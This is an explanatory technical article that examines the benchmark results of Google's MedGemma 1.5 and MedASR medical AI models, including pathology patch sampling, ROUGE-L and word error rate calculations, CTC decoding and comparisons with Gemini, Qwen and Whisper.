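According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, the code finds the tissue on the slide and ignores the empty glass. It then picks a magnification of 5×, 10× or 20× at random and lays a grid of patches, each 896 by 896 pixels, over the tissue. If there are more than 126 patches, it keeps a random 126 in their original order, which take up 32,256 tokens. CT scans get only 85 slices because Google's CT examples come with longer texts.

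The magnification determines how much of the tissue reaches the model. At 10×, one pixel covers about a thousandth of a millimetre, which gives these approximate figures:

| Magnification | Width of a patch | Area of 126 patches | Share of a 15 by 20 mm piece of tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.8 mm | 405 mm² | All |
| 10× | 0.9 mm | 101 mm² | 34% |
| 20× | 0.45 mm | 25 mm² | 8% |

A tiny biopsy may fit completely even at 20×. In the larger piece of tissue, a tumour that spans five patches at 20× has a little over a one-in-three chance of appearing in at least one of the patches the code keeps. *PathoArgus* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a method that spreads some patches across the tissue and picks others for their relevance to the question, instead of choosing them all at random.

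Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), however, found in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* that OpenAI's GPT-5 gained little beyond about 20 patches. Low magnification worked best for identifying an organ or type of cancer, while grading prostate cancer needed more cellular detail. A developer with one task in mind would therefore do better to fix the magnification than to leave it to chance.

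### What a ROUGE-L score of 49.4 means

For its pathology test, Google gave each model the patches from one slide and a label such as "colon biopsy", and asked for a brief diagnosis. It used ROUGE-L to compare the answers for 9,614 slides with the pathologists' original diagnoses. This measure of similar wording depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between:

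ROUGE-L = 100 × 2 × LCS / (words in the generated text + words in the original)

Suppose the original reads "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, margins negative". A model that writes "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, margins positive" matches six of the seven words and scores 86, although it wrongly reports that the surgeon left cancer behind. "Infiltrating breast cancer of moderate grade, completely removed" means nearly the same as the original but scores only 13.

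MedGemma 1 4B scored 2.2 and MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 13.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.2. (The technical report's abstract describes the gain as 47% in macro-F1, but its results table gives the measure as ROUGE-L.)

MedGemma 1 could have known a good deal about pathology and still scored 2.2, because a 300-word answer containing all seven words of the original in the right order would score less than 5. *WILSON* (2026), which compares three other pathology models, also warns that ROUGE scores partly reflect the length of the answers. On Google's multiple-choice questions about single patches, MedGemma 1 scored 69.8% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 70.0%, so recognition of tissue at that level hardly changed. Much of the rise in ROUGE-L probably came from learning how these pathologists phrase a diagnosis.

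Google's training encouraged that. It used about 336,000 slides with their diagnoses, and the reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for a high ROUGE-L score. The Gemini models presumably had no such training in hospital-style shorthand. Weihrauch and colleagues also showed that a poor choice of patches can make general models look much weaker than they are. GPT-5's accuracy on cancer types rose from 15.1% to 39.5% with larger patches, lower magnification and all patches in one prompt. Google's test already used large patches in one prompt, so writing style seems a likelier reason for Gemini's low scores.

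Golden and Mahvar describe the result as matching PolyPath, Google's specialist pathology model, which scored 49.8. *PolyPath* (Ahmed, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash to build the model, which can take in up to 40,000 patches from as many as 50 slides. The comparison is only approximate because PolyPath was tested on 4,763 specimens with one slide each, a different number of cases from Google's MedGemma test.

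Google tested MedGemma 1.5 only on single slides, which also leaves out PolyPath's main strength, its ability to read several slides from one specimen together. At least 63% of the specimens in PolyPath's dataset had more than one slide. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a single-slide version of PolyPath and gave it one random slide per specimen, it scored 49.5 on one-slide specimens but 31.4 on those with ten or more slides, where the full PolyPath scored 36.4.

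Two pathologists also rated PolyPath's text for specimens with two to five slides and judged it at least as good as the original diagnosis in 68% of cases. The technical report has no such ratings for MedGemma 1.5. It justifies using ROUGE-L by the measure's correlation with pathologists' ratings in the PolyPath study. But Ahmed and colleagues found that ROUGE-L scores varied widely among texts with the same rating, and concluded that the measure can't replace expert review.

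*PathReportEval* (Singh, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) calls word-overlap measures "weakly aligned with clinical correctness". In a 2025 contest for pathology reports, for example, two teams scored 0.856 and 0.857 on ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, but 0.808 and 0.679 on key terms (*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, 2026). The organisers gave ROUGE a weight of 0.15 in the ranking and key terms 0.4, according to *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (2026).

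Like the patient histories in the MRI test, the specimen label may reveal part of the answer, since a few diagnoses account for many colon biopsies. Liu and colleagues found that a model given no images could answer 71% of the questions in SlideBench, another pathology test. Google hasn't published a score for the model without images on this test either.

### Locating structures on a chest X-ray

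MedGemma 1.5 can answer a question such as "Where is the heart?" with the coordinates of a box. Google compared its boxes with the reference boxes in Chest ImaGenome, a public chest X-ray dataset, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one box

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 45 pixels, they overlap in an area of 55 by 100, or 5,500 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 − 5,500 = 14,500 square pixels, so their IoU is 5,500 / 14,500, or 0.38.

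MedGemma 1.5 averaged 0.38 over 10,000 examples, or 38.0 on Google's scale of 0 to 100. On that scale, MedGemma 1 averaged 3.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.1 and the specialist model CoCa-CXR scored between 30.7 and 34.4. A model that placed 38% of its boxes perfectly and missed the rest entirely would get the same average as MedGemma 1.5, so the average doesn't mean that a typical box is off by 45% of its width.

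Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on about 40,000 examples from Chest ImaGenome, separate from the test examples. The large gain therefore shows that the model learned to give a new kind of answer, but not how well it would do on another hospital's X-rays. The test also covers normal anatomy, such as the heart, which is much easier to draw a box around than a faint tumour.

### Changes over time and single X-rays

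The MS-CXR-T test gives the model a new X-ray and an older one of the same patient. The model must classify a condition, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, as improved, unchanged or worse. These three answers are not equally common, so Google reports macro-accuracy, which gives them equal weight. Choosing the same answer every time would score 33%.

MedGemma 1.5 scored 65.7%, compared with 61.1% for MedGemma 1 and 59.0% for plain Gemma 3 4B. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.3%, and BioViL-T, a specialist model from 2023, scored 68.5%. The 4.6-point gain over MedGemma 1 is modest but probably real, since the test has 1,326 examples.

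For individual X-rays, the two versions of MedGemma perform about the same. The average F1 for common findings went from 48.1 to 48.2 on the CheXpert dataset and from 50.1 to 48.4 on CXR14. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, MedGemma 1.5 scored 89.5 in one evaluation and 41.5 in another for the same five conditions. The higher score comes from X-rays whose labels radiologists had checked, with unclear cases excluded. For the lower score, Google used a different selection of X-rays and counted missing and uncertain labels as negative.

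Golden and Mahvar also report that the average score on single medical images rose from 59% to 62%. Two of the seven scores in that average account for almost the whole gain. Accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%, and a measure of clinical content in X-ray reports rose from 21.9 to 27.2.

### Independent tests on chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. MedGemma 1.5 answered 58.2% correctly. Always answering no would score 52.0%, and the text-only MedGemma 27B scored 55.3% without the X-rays. On the questions that can't be answered without the image, MedGemma 1.5 had a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, where chance is 50%. Google's newer and larger general model, Gemma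 4 26B, reached 63.4%.

The team then swapped the X-rays while keeping the questions the same. This test showed that MedGemma 1.5 uses the image, but not reliably. It changed 53.5% of its previously correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer (ideally 100%), and 23.9% when the correct answer stayed the same (ideally 0%).

MedGemma did better than any other system that reliably used the images at basing its answers on the area showing the finding. Radiologists had marked this area on 452 X-rays. Blacking it out changed a third of MedGemma's correct answers, while a black box of the same size in a far corner changed only 5.6%. However, MedGemma's confidence was no guide to which answers depended on the marked area, averaging 99.7% for correct answers that stayed the same without it and 95.0% for those that changed.

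Most of the test apparently used images of only 224 by 224 pixels. MedGemma's encoder expects images four times as wide, so the low resolution may have lowered its scores. But two radiologists who read a subset of 200 cases from the same displays got 82% and 86% right, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi tested whether MedGemma 1.5 could check the position of tubes and catheters on 500 chest X-rays. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It did well on breathing tubes (0.81 to 0.96) but was close to chance on central venous catheters (0.52 to 0.56), as were the other four models tested. MedGemma answered yes to 57% of the questions, although the correct answer was yes for only 13%.

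### Exams, patient records and laboratory reports

MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, up from 64.4%. It also gained about four points on two similar exams, MedMCQA and AfriMed-QA. Google attributes the model's gains on text to better distillation and reinforcement learning.

On EHRQA, a set of questions about computer-generated patient records, the 4B model's score rose from 67.6% to 89.6%. Training on similar questions explains the rise. Google added part of EHRQA to the 4B model's training data for version 1.5, having already used it to train MedGemma 1 27B, which scored 90.5%. The training data did not include the test questions, but it included thousands like them.

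Another test, EHRNoteQA, uses real hospital discharge notes that Google kept out of development. The score on this test rose only from 79.4% to 80.4%, or about ten more correct answers out of 962. A hospital searching its own records would probably see a gain closer to this than to the 22 points on EHRQA.

In the laboratory report test, the model converts a picture of a report into a structured list of test names, results and units. The average macro-F1 rose from 60 to 78 over four datasets:

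| Dataset | Test reports | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR Dataset 2 | 170 | 84 | 78 | 91 |
| EHR Dataset 3 | 702 | 61 | 50 | 71 |
| EHR Dataset 4 (synthetic) | 56 | 41 | 25 | 64 |
| Mendeley (public) | 14 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Average | | 67 | 60 | 78 |

Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on other reports from the first three datasets. The score didn't change on the fourth, the only public one, though 14 reports are too few to support a firm conclusion. Plain Gemma 3 4B averages 67, so MedGemma 1's medical training seems to have made it worse at reading documents. Roughly 8 of the 18 points that version 1.5 gained only make up for that loss.

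In Erickson and Salehi's tests on text, MedGemma 1.5 identified findings in 1,000 Spanish chest X-ray reports with an AUROC of 0.946. But when they asked it to judge from product descriptions whether medical devices are safe in an MRI scanner, it identified none of the 333 unsafe ones.

### What got worse

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (questions about medical images) | 72.3 | 59.8 | −12.5 |
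| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 73.4 | 67.6 | −5.8 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 39.1 | 33.8 | −5.3 |
| VQA-RAD (questions about radiology images) | 49.9 | 48.1 | −1.8 |

Google attributes the losses to a trade-off, saying that intensive training on medical images may leave a 4B model with less capacity for other tasks. MMLU Pro results support the idea that medical training reduces performance elsewhere, but not that small models are especially affected. Gemma 3 4B, which had no medical training, scored 4.5 points higher than MedGemma 1 4B (43.6 against 39.1). The gap between the 27B versions was larger, at 7.3 points (67.5 against 60.2).

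Google also criticises the SLAKE and VQA-RAD tests. Both score answers by the words they share with a reference answer, and the reference answers follow no standard form. If the reference is "left lung" and a model answers "in the left lung", it loses a third of the marks. *Frequency-Domain Dual-Branch Fusion for Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar problem with exact matching, which counts partly correct answers as wrong, and notes that VQA-RAD has more varied wording than SLAKE. The tests are also small, with 1,061 questions in the standard test set for SLAKE and 451 in the one for VQA-RAD, according to *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026).

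The criticism of the scoring is fair, but it doesn't explain the drop on SLAKE. Both versions of MedGemma answered the same questions, so the scoring could be responsible only if the new version words its answers differently. In that case, VQA-RAD should have suffered at least as much, since its wording is more varied, but it fell by less than 2 points. Google calls the losses on both tests minor, though 12.5 points on SLAKE is hard to call minor. Google also uses a word-overlap score, ROUGE-L, for the largest gain it reports.

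Google suggests fine-tuning to recover performance on narrower tasks. Specialised models show there is room for improvement. *QCAP-VQA* (2026) reports 84% accuracy on SLAKE and 77% on VQA-RAD, though accuracy isn't directly comparable with Google's word-overlap score. Developers who already use MedGemma 1 for questions about single images should compare both versions before switching.

### MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3 VL 4B

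Qwen3 VL 4B is a general-purpose model the same size as MedGemma 1.5, released about half a year after the Gemma 3 models that MedGemma is based on. It beat MedGemma 1.5 on all six medical knowledge exams in Google's comparison, but scored lower on every image test for which Google reports results for both models.

| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 69.1 | 76.8 |
| PubMedQA | 67.6 | 74.8 |
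| EHRNoteQA | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| EHRQA | 89.6 | 87.3 |
| Pathology patches | 70.0 | 41.8 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 76.8 | 41.9 |
| Chest X-ray findings (CheXpert) | 48.2 | 33.5 |
| SLAKE | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| VQA-RAD | 48.1 | 46.9 |

Qwen's lead on discharge notes is especially significant because Google promotes MedGemma for reading patient records. Developers who work only with text have little reason to choose MedGemma 1.5 over Qwen at this size. On pathology and eye images, MedGemma leads by around 30 points, and differences in prompts are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

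MedGemma 1.5's advantage on images doesn't necessarily hold against larger general models. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the 32B version of Qwen3 VL answered 65.0% of the questions correctly, nearly seven percentage points more than MedGemma 1.5, but it has eight times as many parameters.

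## How MedASR turns dictation into text

MedASR divides a recording into 40-millisecond frames, estimates which of 512 word fragments each frame belongs to, and merges the results into text. Unlike Whisper and MedGemma, it doesn't base each piece of its output on the pieces before it. This keeps it small and steady on long recordings but makes it worse at choosing between words that sound alike.

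### Why dictation is hard to transcribe

Medical terms are a small share of what doctors say, but mistakes in them do the most harm. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) found that drugs, diagnoses and similar terms made up 2.7% of the words in a set of mock consultations. A transcript can therefore be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. Some terms that are dangerous to confuse differ by one syllable, such as hypotension (low blood pressure) and hypertension (high blood pressure).

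Doctors also dictate punctuation and layout by saying "period" and "new paragraph", and they spell out names and read numbers digit by digit. In *From dictations to clinical reports using machine translation*, Finley, Salloum and colleagues (2018) estimated from informal experiments that more than half of the spoken words need some change before they go into a finished report. Salloum, Finley and colleagues say in *Deep Learning for Punctuation Restoration in Medical Reports* that clinicians in a hurry often leave out the punctuation commands, so software has to handle dictation with and without them.

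The word "colon" can mean a punctuation mark or part of the bowel, and only the context shows which. *Symphony for Speech-to-Text* (Nix, James and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken punctuation on short English dictations. Whisper produced the right mark for 42% of the commands, and only 29% of the marks it wrote matched a command. Nix and colleagues work for Corti, which sells a competing system, but the result is plausible because people rarely say "comma" in ordinary speech.

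Some dictations are also long. Wu and colleagues give these figures for Google's own collection:

| Specialty | Speakers | Hours | 90% are shorter than | 99% are shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 573 | 944 | 2.5 min | 6.2 min |
| Family medicine | 831 | 1,131 | 8.8 min | 17.3 min |
| Internal medicine | 1,185 | 1,402 | 9.6 min | 18.2 min |
| General and internal medicine | 1,265 | 1,086 | 10.1 min | 20.2 min |
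| All | 3,844 | 4,562 | 7.4 min | 15.6 min |

They write that dictations in the last two specialties frequently exceed 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), but their figures show that fewer than 5% do. Across the whole collection, fewer than 5% last ten minutes or more. Even a seven-minute dictation, though, is 14 times as long as the 30 seconds of audio that Whisper processes at once.

### From sound to word pieces

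MedASR takes single-channel audio sampled 16,000 times per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. Two filtering steps then each halve the number of these snapshots, reducing it from 100 to 25 per second overall.

The frames pass through a 17-layer encoder called a Conformer. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *Conformer*, combining convolution with attention in every layer. Convolution slides a small filter along the recording and computes each frame's new values from its near neighbours, which helps the model detect short patterns such as the burst of air that distinguishes "p" from "b". Attention relates each frame to all the others in the 20 seconds, both earlier and later. If a doctor mentions a colonoscopy, this can help the model interpret an ambiguous "colon" several seconds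 away. Gulati and colleagues found that the combination outperformed earlier models built on either method alone.

After the last layer, MedASR computes probabilities for 512 word pieces, which are letters, syllables and short words. A drug name doesn't have to be in the vocabulary, because the model can assemble it from pieces. Wu and colleagues chose a small vocabulary to limit the model's size. With MedGemma's 262,000 tokens, this last step alone would need about 134 million parameters, more than the 105 million in all of MedASR.

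### Learning without knowing when each word was spoken

A transcript records what the doctor said but not when, so the training data don't show which frame belongs to which word piece. MedASR handles this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds a blank symbol meaning "nothing new here". To turn the frame-by-frame output into text, CTC merges identical neighbouring symbols, then deletes the blanks.

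In a simplified example with single letters, the frames m, m, blank, m become "mm" because the first two merge into one m and the blank keeps the last m separate. Four frames of m with no blank would become a single "m", which could turn 5 mm into 5 m in a radiology report.

Several series of frames can produce the same text. Suppose the model gives m a probability of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 in four successive frames, and gives the blank the rest. There are five ways to get "mm":

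| Frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| m, m, blank, m | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.389 |
| m, blank, blank, m | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.259 |
| m, blank, m, m | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.065 |
| blank, m, blank, m | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.043 |
| m, blank, m, blank | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.007 |

The training objective adds them up:

loss = −log Σ *P*(*z* | *x*)

Here *x* is the recording, and the sum runs over every series of frames *z* that collapses to the correct transcript. In the example, the sum is 0.763 and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is 0.27. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of any series that gives the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark the timing by hand.

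Multiplying the probabilities is only valid because CTC treats the frames as independent once the encoder has processed the recording. This independence lets MedASR compute the probabilities for all 500 frames at the same time, but it also means the output stage doesn't check whether neighbouring word pieces form a sensible phrase.

Wu and colleagues also ran each training clip through the encoder twice, with different parts of the sound masked each time, and penalised disagreement between the two results:

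total loss = average CTC loss + 0.2 × (KL(*P*₁ ‖ *P*₂) + KL(*P*₂ ‖ *P*₁))

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two sets of predictions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty trains the model to use the surrounding sound when part of a word is missing.

### Audiobooks first, then dictation

MedASR was first trained on Libriheavy, a collection of 50,000 hours of English audiobooks (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It keeps the books' punctuation and capital letters, which many public speech collections remove. Wu and colleagues chose it for these features because doctors need text that is ready to print.

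Google then fine-tuned the model on dictation from the four specialties in the table above. Wu and colleagues report a total of 4,562 hours, while Google's model documentation lists about 5,000. The transcripts use tags to distinguish spoken commands from punctuation that a typist added. According to a thread on Google's developer forum, a dictated comma appears as {comma}, and one that the typist added appears as an ordinary comma. The tag {period} occurs about 628,000 times. The commands don't follow a fixed list, so "new paragraph", "next paragraph", "new line" and "newline" each have their own tag. MedASR also writes these tags in its output, and developers have to convert them.

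Memory limits kept each fine-tuning example to 20 seconds. As with 3D scans, attention makes long inputs costly. A ten-minute dictation of 15,000 frames would need 225 million comparisons per layer, while thirty pieces of 500 frames need 7.5 million. But to cut a transcript into matching pieces, Google first had to find out which words fell into which 20 seconds:

1. It trained a first model on recordings that were already short, up to 36 seconds.
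2. It used this model to align each full recording with its transcript, by finding the most likely frames for each word piece of the known text.
3. It cut the recordings every 20 seconds, together with the aligned text.
4. It trained a new model on the pieces, and went through the cycle of training and alignment twice in all.

The cuts don't follow word boundaries, so one segment may end with "pneumo" and the next begin with "thorax". This does little harm because CTC needs only the right word pieces in the right order.

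Fine-tuning processed about 38 million clips, in 300,000 steps of 128 clips each. The collection yields about 820,000 clips of 20 seconds, so the model must have processed each one nearly 50 times. It seems to have lost some general ability during fine-tuning. The developer handy-computer, who converted MedASR for use in other software, measured a word error rate of 17.9% on LibriSpeech and cites about 5% for a small Whisper model. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, the kind of speech MedASR was first trained on. Differences in formatting, such as digits in place of number words, may account for part of the gap.

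In the same conversion, a compressed file of 122 megabytes, less than a third of the full size, had no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Joining the pieces of a long recording

MedASR processes a long dictation in windows of 20 seconds, each starting 18 seconds after the one before. Neighbouring windows overlap by 2 seconds, and the frames in the overlap get two sets of predictions. Those near the edge of a window tend to be less reliable, because the encoder has little sound on one side to work with. Google therefore averages the two sets, using weights from a curve called a Hann window:

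weight = sin²(π × *t* / 20)

Here *t* is the frame's position in the window, in seconds. The weight is 1 in the middle of the window and falls to 0 at both ends. A frame half a second into an overlap is 18.5 seconds into the old window and 0.5 seconds into the new one. Its weights are 0.054 and 0.006, so the old window contributes 90% of the average and the new one 10%. One second into the overlap, each window contributes half. On public recordings of chest X-ray dictation, Wu and colleagues consistently got fewer errors with these weights than with equal ones.

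With an 18-second step, about eight ninths of a long recording lies outside the overlaps and needs no averaging. For live dictation, the window can advance by 0.32 seconds instead. Each frame then appears in about 62 windows, and its prediction settles as those windows are processed. The shorter step takes about 56 times as much computation, which is practical for a model of this size, and it barely changed the error rates in Google's tests. Ryan, a radiology developer, reported in *Provenance of KenLM model included with MedASR* that live transcripts differed from offline ones in 3.5% of the words.

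Whisper is less stable on long recordings. Because each new word depends on the text so far, a phrase that has already appeared twice can become the most likely continuation. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes repeated sequences and passages that nobody spoke, most often in long recordings with silences. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), invented text became noticeably more common once a file exceeded 30 seconds, the length of one Whisper segment. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still writes sentences for audio that contains no speech. Wu and colleagues add that such models can lose alignment with the recording and skip whole passages.

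MedASR's windows start at fixed times and the encoder never receives earlier text, so a mistake in one window has little effect on the next. Each word piece also needs at least one frame, which limits how much text the model can invent for a given length of audio.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method eliminated drift and hallucination. They found that the error rate stays steady when the distance between windows changes, which is evidence against drift. But they didn't count repeated or invented passages, as *Distil-Whisper* did, or test the model on recordings without speech. Whisper's users can also reduce the problem by using a speech detector to cut recordings into suitable pieces before transcription. Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023) did this in *WhisperX* and got fewer repeated and invented passages.

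### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding is the quickest way to get text from the probabilities. It takes the most likely symbol in each frame and applies the CTC rule, but it can miss the most likely text. Suppose the blank has a probability of 0.6 and m has a probability of 0.4 in each of two frames. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and writes nothing, which has a probability of 0.36. The text "m" has a probability of 0.64, because it can come from m and m (0.16), m and blank (0.24), or blank and m (0.24).

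Beam search keeps several candidate texts as it moves through the frames, and adds up the different routes to each one. Google keeps eight. This also makes it possible to bring in a language model, which scores how plausible the wording is. In the usual form:

score = log *P*_CTC(text | recording) + *λ* × log *P*_LM(text)

The number *λ* sets the weight of the language model. In an invented example, the speaker says "terminal ileum". "Ileum" (part of the small bowel) sounds the same as "ilium" (a hip bone), and from the sound alone, the probabilities might be 0.45 for "ileum" and 0.55 for "ilium". After the word "terminal", a language model might give "ileum" a probability of 0.6 and "ilium" 0.01. With *λ* set to 1, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.27 for "ileum" and 0.0055 for "ilium", so beam search correctly writes "terminal ileum".

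Google supplies a 6-gram language model, which predicts each word piece from the five before it. A single long drug name can take up all five. The model was built from the transcripts of the dictation collection, according to an answer on Google's forum. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it still removed 12 to 15% of the word errors left by greedy decoding, including on the public chest X-ray dictations.

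A language model can also introduce errors by replacing a rare name the doctor said with a common one. Developers can use a language model built from their own reports instead, which should help with local vocabulary.

### Passing the transcript to MedGemma

MedASR and MedGemma exchange only text. Google's *MedASR* overview page gives the example of writing a SOAP note, a standard record of what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The developer's program runs the recording through MedASR, replaces tags such as {period} with punctuation, adds an instruction such as "Write a SOAP note from this dictation" before the transcript, and sends both to MedGemma. Golden and Mahvar also suggest using MedASR to ask MedGemma questions by voice instead of typing them.

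MedGemma receives neither the audio nor MedASR's probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a word with a probability of 51% from one with 99%. It may still correct some mistakes from context. Finley and colleagues trained a much older translation system to turn raw transcripts into finished reports, and it changed a misheard "i v profile" back into "ibuprofen". In the same sentence, though, it kept "missing" where the speaker had said "as soon as". A more fluent model could make such errors harder to spot by writing a sensible sentence around the wrong word.

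Google's example starts from a recording of a patient visit, which is a questionable use of MedASR. The model's medical training data consisted mainly of recordings of doctors dictating alone. Behling found that it made more than twice as many word errors as a small Whisper model on mock consultations, even though the test used only the doctor's side of the conversation.

### Limits that Google states

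Google lists these weaknesses in the model documentation:

- **Language and speakers.** All the training data is in English. Most speakers grew up in the United States with English as their first language, and more were men than women.
- **Sound quality.** Most recordings come from good microphones, so accuracy may fall with background noise or poor equipment.
- **Vocabulary.** The model may not know some drugs and procedures, especially those that came into use in the past ten years.
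- **Dates.** Google trained the model on de-identified data, so it may handle date formats badly.

When Ryan dictated "10 January 2026" under the heading "Comparison", MedASR replaced the date with a tag for unintelligible speech. Radiologists routinely name the earlier scan they are comparing with, so this weakness with dates affects one of the uses Google recommends most.

Google recommends fine-tuning MedASR for accents, noisy rooms, new vocabulary and dates, and provides a notebook with the code. Accents may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Behling found that, on recordings of accented English with many drug names, MedASR made fewer errors on medical terms than small general-purpose models.

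Google also had people check 100 transcripts for dangerous mistakes, such as wrong drugs, doses or diagnoses. It calls the results acceptable under its internal policies but doesn't say how many mistakes they found. Even if they found none, a sample of 100 could not rule out a dangerous mistake in up to 3% of transcripts.

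## The comparison with Whisper: 82% fewer errors

MedASR made 82% fewer word errors than Whisper large-v3 on dictations from the collection Google used to train it, and 58% fewer on public recordings of chest X-ray dictation. When outside groups later tested MedASR, it did well on medical terms in short recordings of accented English but very badly on conversations between doctors and patients.

### How word error rate works

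Word error rate (WER) is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct version. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions) and I the number of added words (insertions). N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

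Suppose a radiologist dictates "no acute fracture of the left hip" and the software writes "acute fracture of the left tip". That is one deletion and one substitution in seven words, so the WER is 2/7, or 29%. Any reader would spot "tip" as a mistake. Without "no", the report describes a fracture the patient doesn't have, but WER counts both errors equally. A harmless transcript, "no acute fracture of a left tip", would also score 29%.

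The rate can exceed 100%, because software can add any number of words that nobody said. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), which tested software for breast cancer team meetings, Whisper large-v3 had a mean WER of 39%, but its three worst results were 303%, 244% and 205%. A few transcripts like these can raise an average considerably.

The error rate also depends on how results are averaged across dictations. If one dictation has 50 errors in 1,000 words and another has 10 errors in 50 words, pooling the errors gives 60/1,050, or 5.7%, while averaging the two rates gives 12.5%. Google doesn't state which method it used.

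*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, puts the error rate of professional human transcribers at about 6%. MedASR's 5.2% is slightly lower, but the two figures come from different recordings, and error rates vary greatly with the recording. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* lists published rates from 7.4% for general dictation to 97–98% for nursing documentation.

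### Tracing the 82%

The announcement by Golden and Mahvar gives a WER of 5.2% for MedASR and 28.2% for Whisper on Google's internal dictations:

(28.2 − 5.2) / 28.2 = 0.82

In a 300-word dictation, that would mean about 16 errors instead of 85. The 58% comes from the public chest X-ray dictations, where MedASR again scored 5.2% and Whisper scored 12.5%.

The next table combines the scores from Wu and colleagues with those in Google's model documentation. All figures are percentages. The last column compares Whisper with MedASR's best results, which use the added language model.

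| Recordings | MedASR with language model | MedASR greedy (paper) | MedASR greedy (documentation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whisper large-v3 | Fewer errors than Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 82 |
| Family medicine | 5.8 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 32.5 | 82 |
| General and internal medicine | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 33.1 | 79 |
| Internal medicine | 8.7 | 9.9 | not given | 21.3 | 44.5 | 80 |
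| Chest X-rays (public) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 58 |

The figures 5.2% and 28.2% don't appear together in any row, so they are probably averages over several internal sets. A plain average of the three sets in the documentation gives 5.8% and 30.3%, which are both too high. An average that gave radiology about 60% of the weight would match both figures, although radiology accounts for only a fifth of the hours in the whole collection. The weighting hardly affects the headline figure, since the reduction is between 79% and 82% in every specialty.

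The paper and the documentation give the same scores with the language model but different ones for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. The documentation's figures are 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, and neither document explains why. They may come from a simpler way of joining the 20-second windows. Without the language model, a developer can still expect 76 to 79% fewer errors than Whisper on recordings like Google's by the paper's figures, or 72 to 75% fewer by the documentation's.

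However, in *Comparison of Whisper vs Medasr*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user reza_razmara reported that greedy MedASR did worse than Whisper on a dictation about a brain MRI. MedASR's transcript contained misspellings such as "toumors" and "lylymphoma". Google's staff suggested adding the language model. This was only one recording, and the user suspected it was noisy.

### An advantage from familiar recordings

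For the internal tests, Wu and colleagues set aside about 5% of the speakers in the collection, roughly 190 people, and used none of their recordings for training. MedASR therefore couldn't do well just by having learned their voices.

But MedASR had learned much else about the collection, including how its transcribers write and probably what kinds of microphone the doctors use. The language model was also built from the collection's transcripts. Whisper and Gemini had none of this preparation.

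The scores suggest that it helped. The public X-ray dictations were evidently much easier than Google's radiology recordings for Whisper and the two Gemini models. Whisper's WER fell from 25.3% on Google's recordings to 12.5% on the public ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 10.0% to 5.9%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, from 24.4% to 9.3%. MedASR's rose slightly, from 4.6% to 5.2%. If MedASR led only because it was better at transcribing radiology, its WER should have fallen too.

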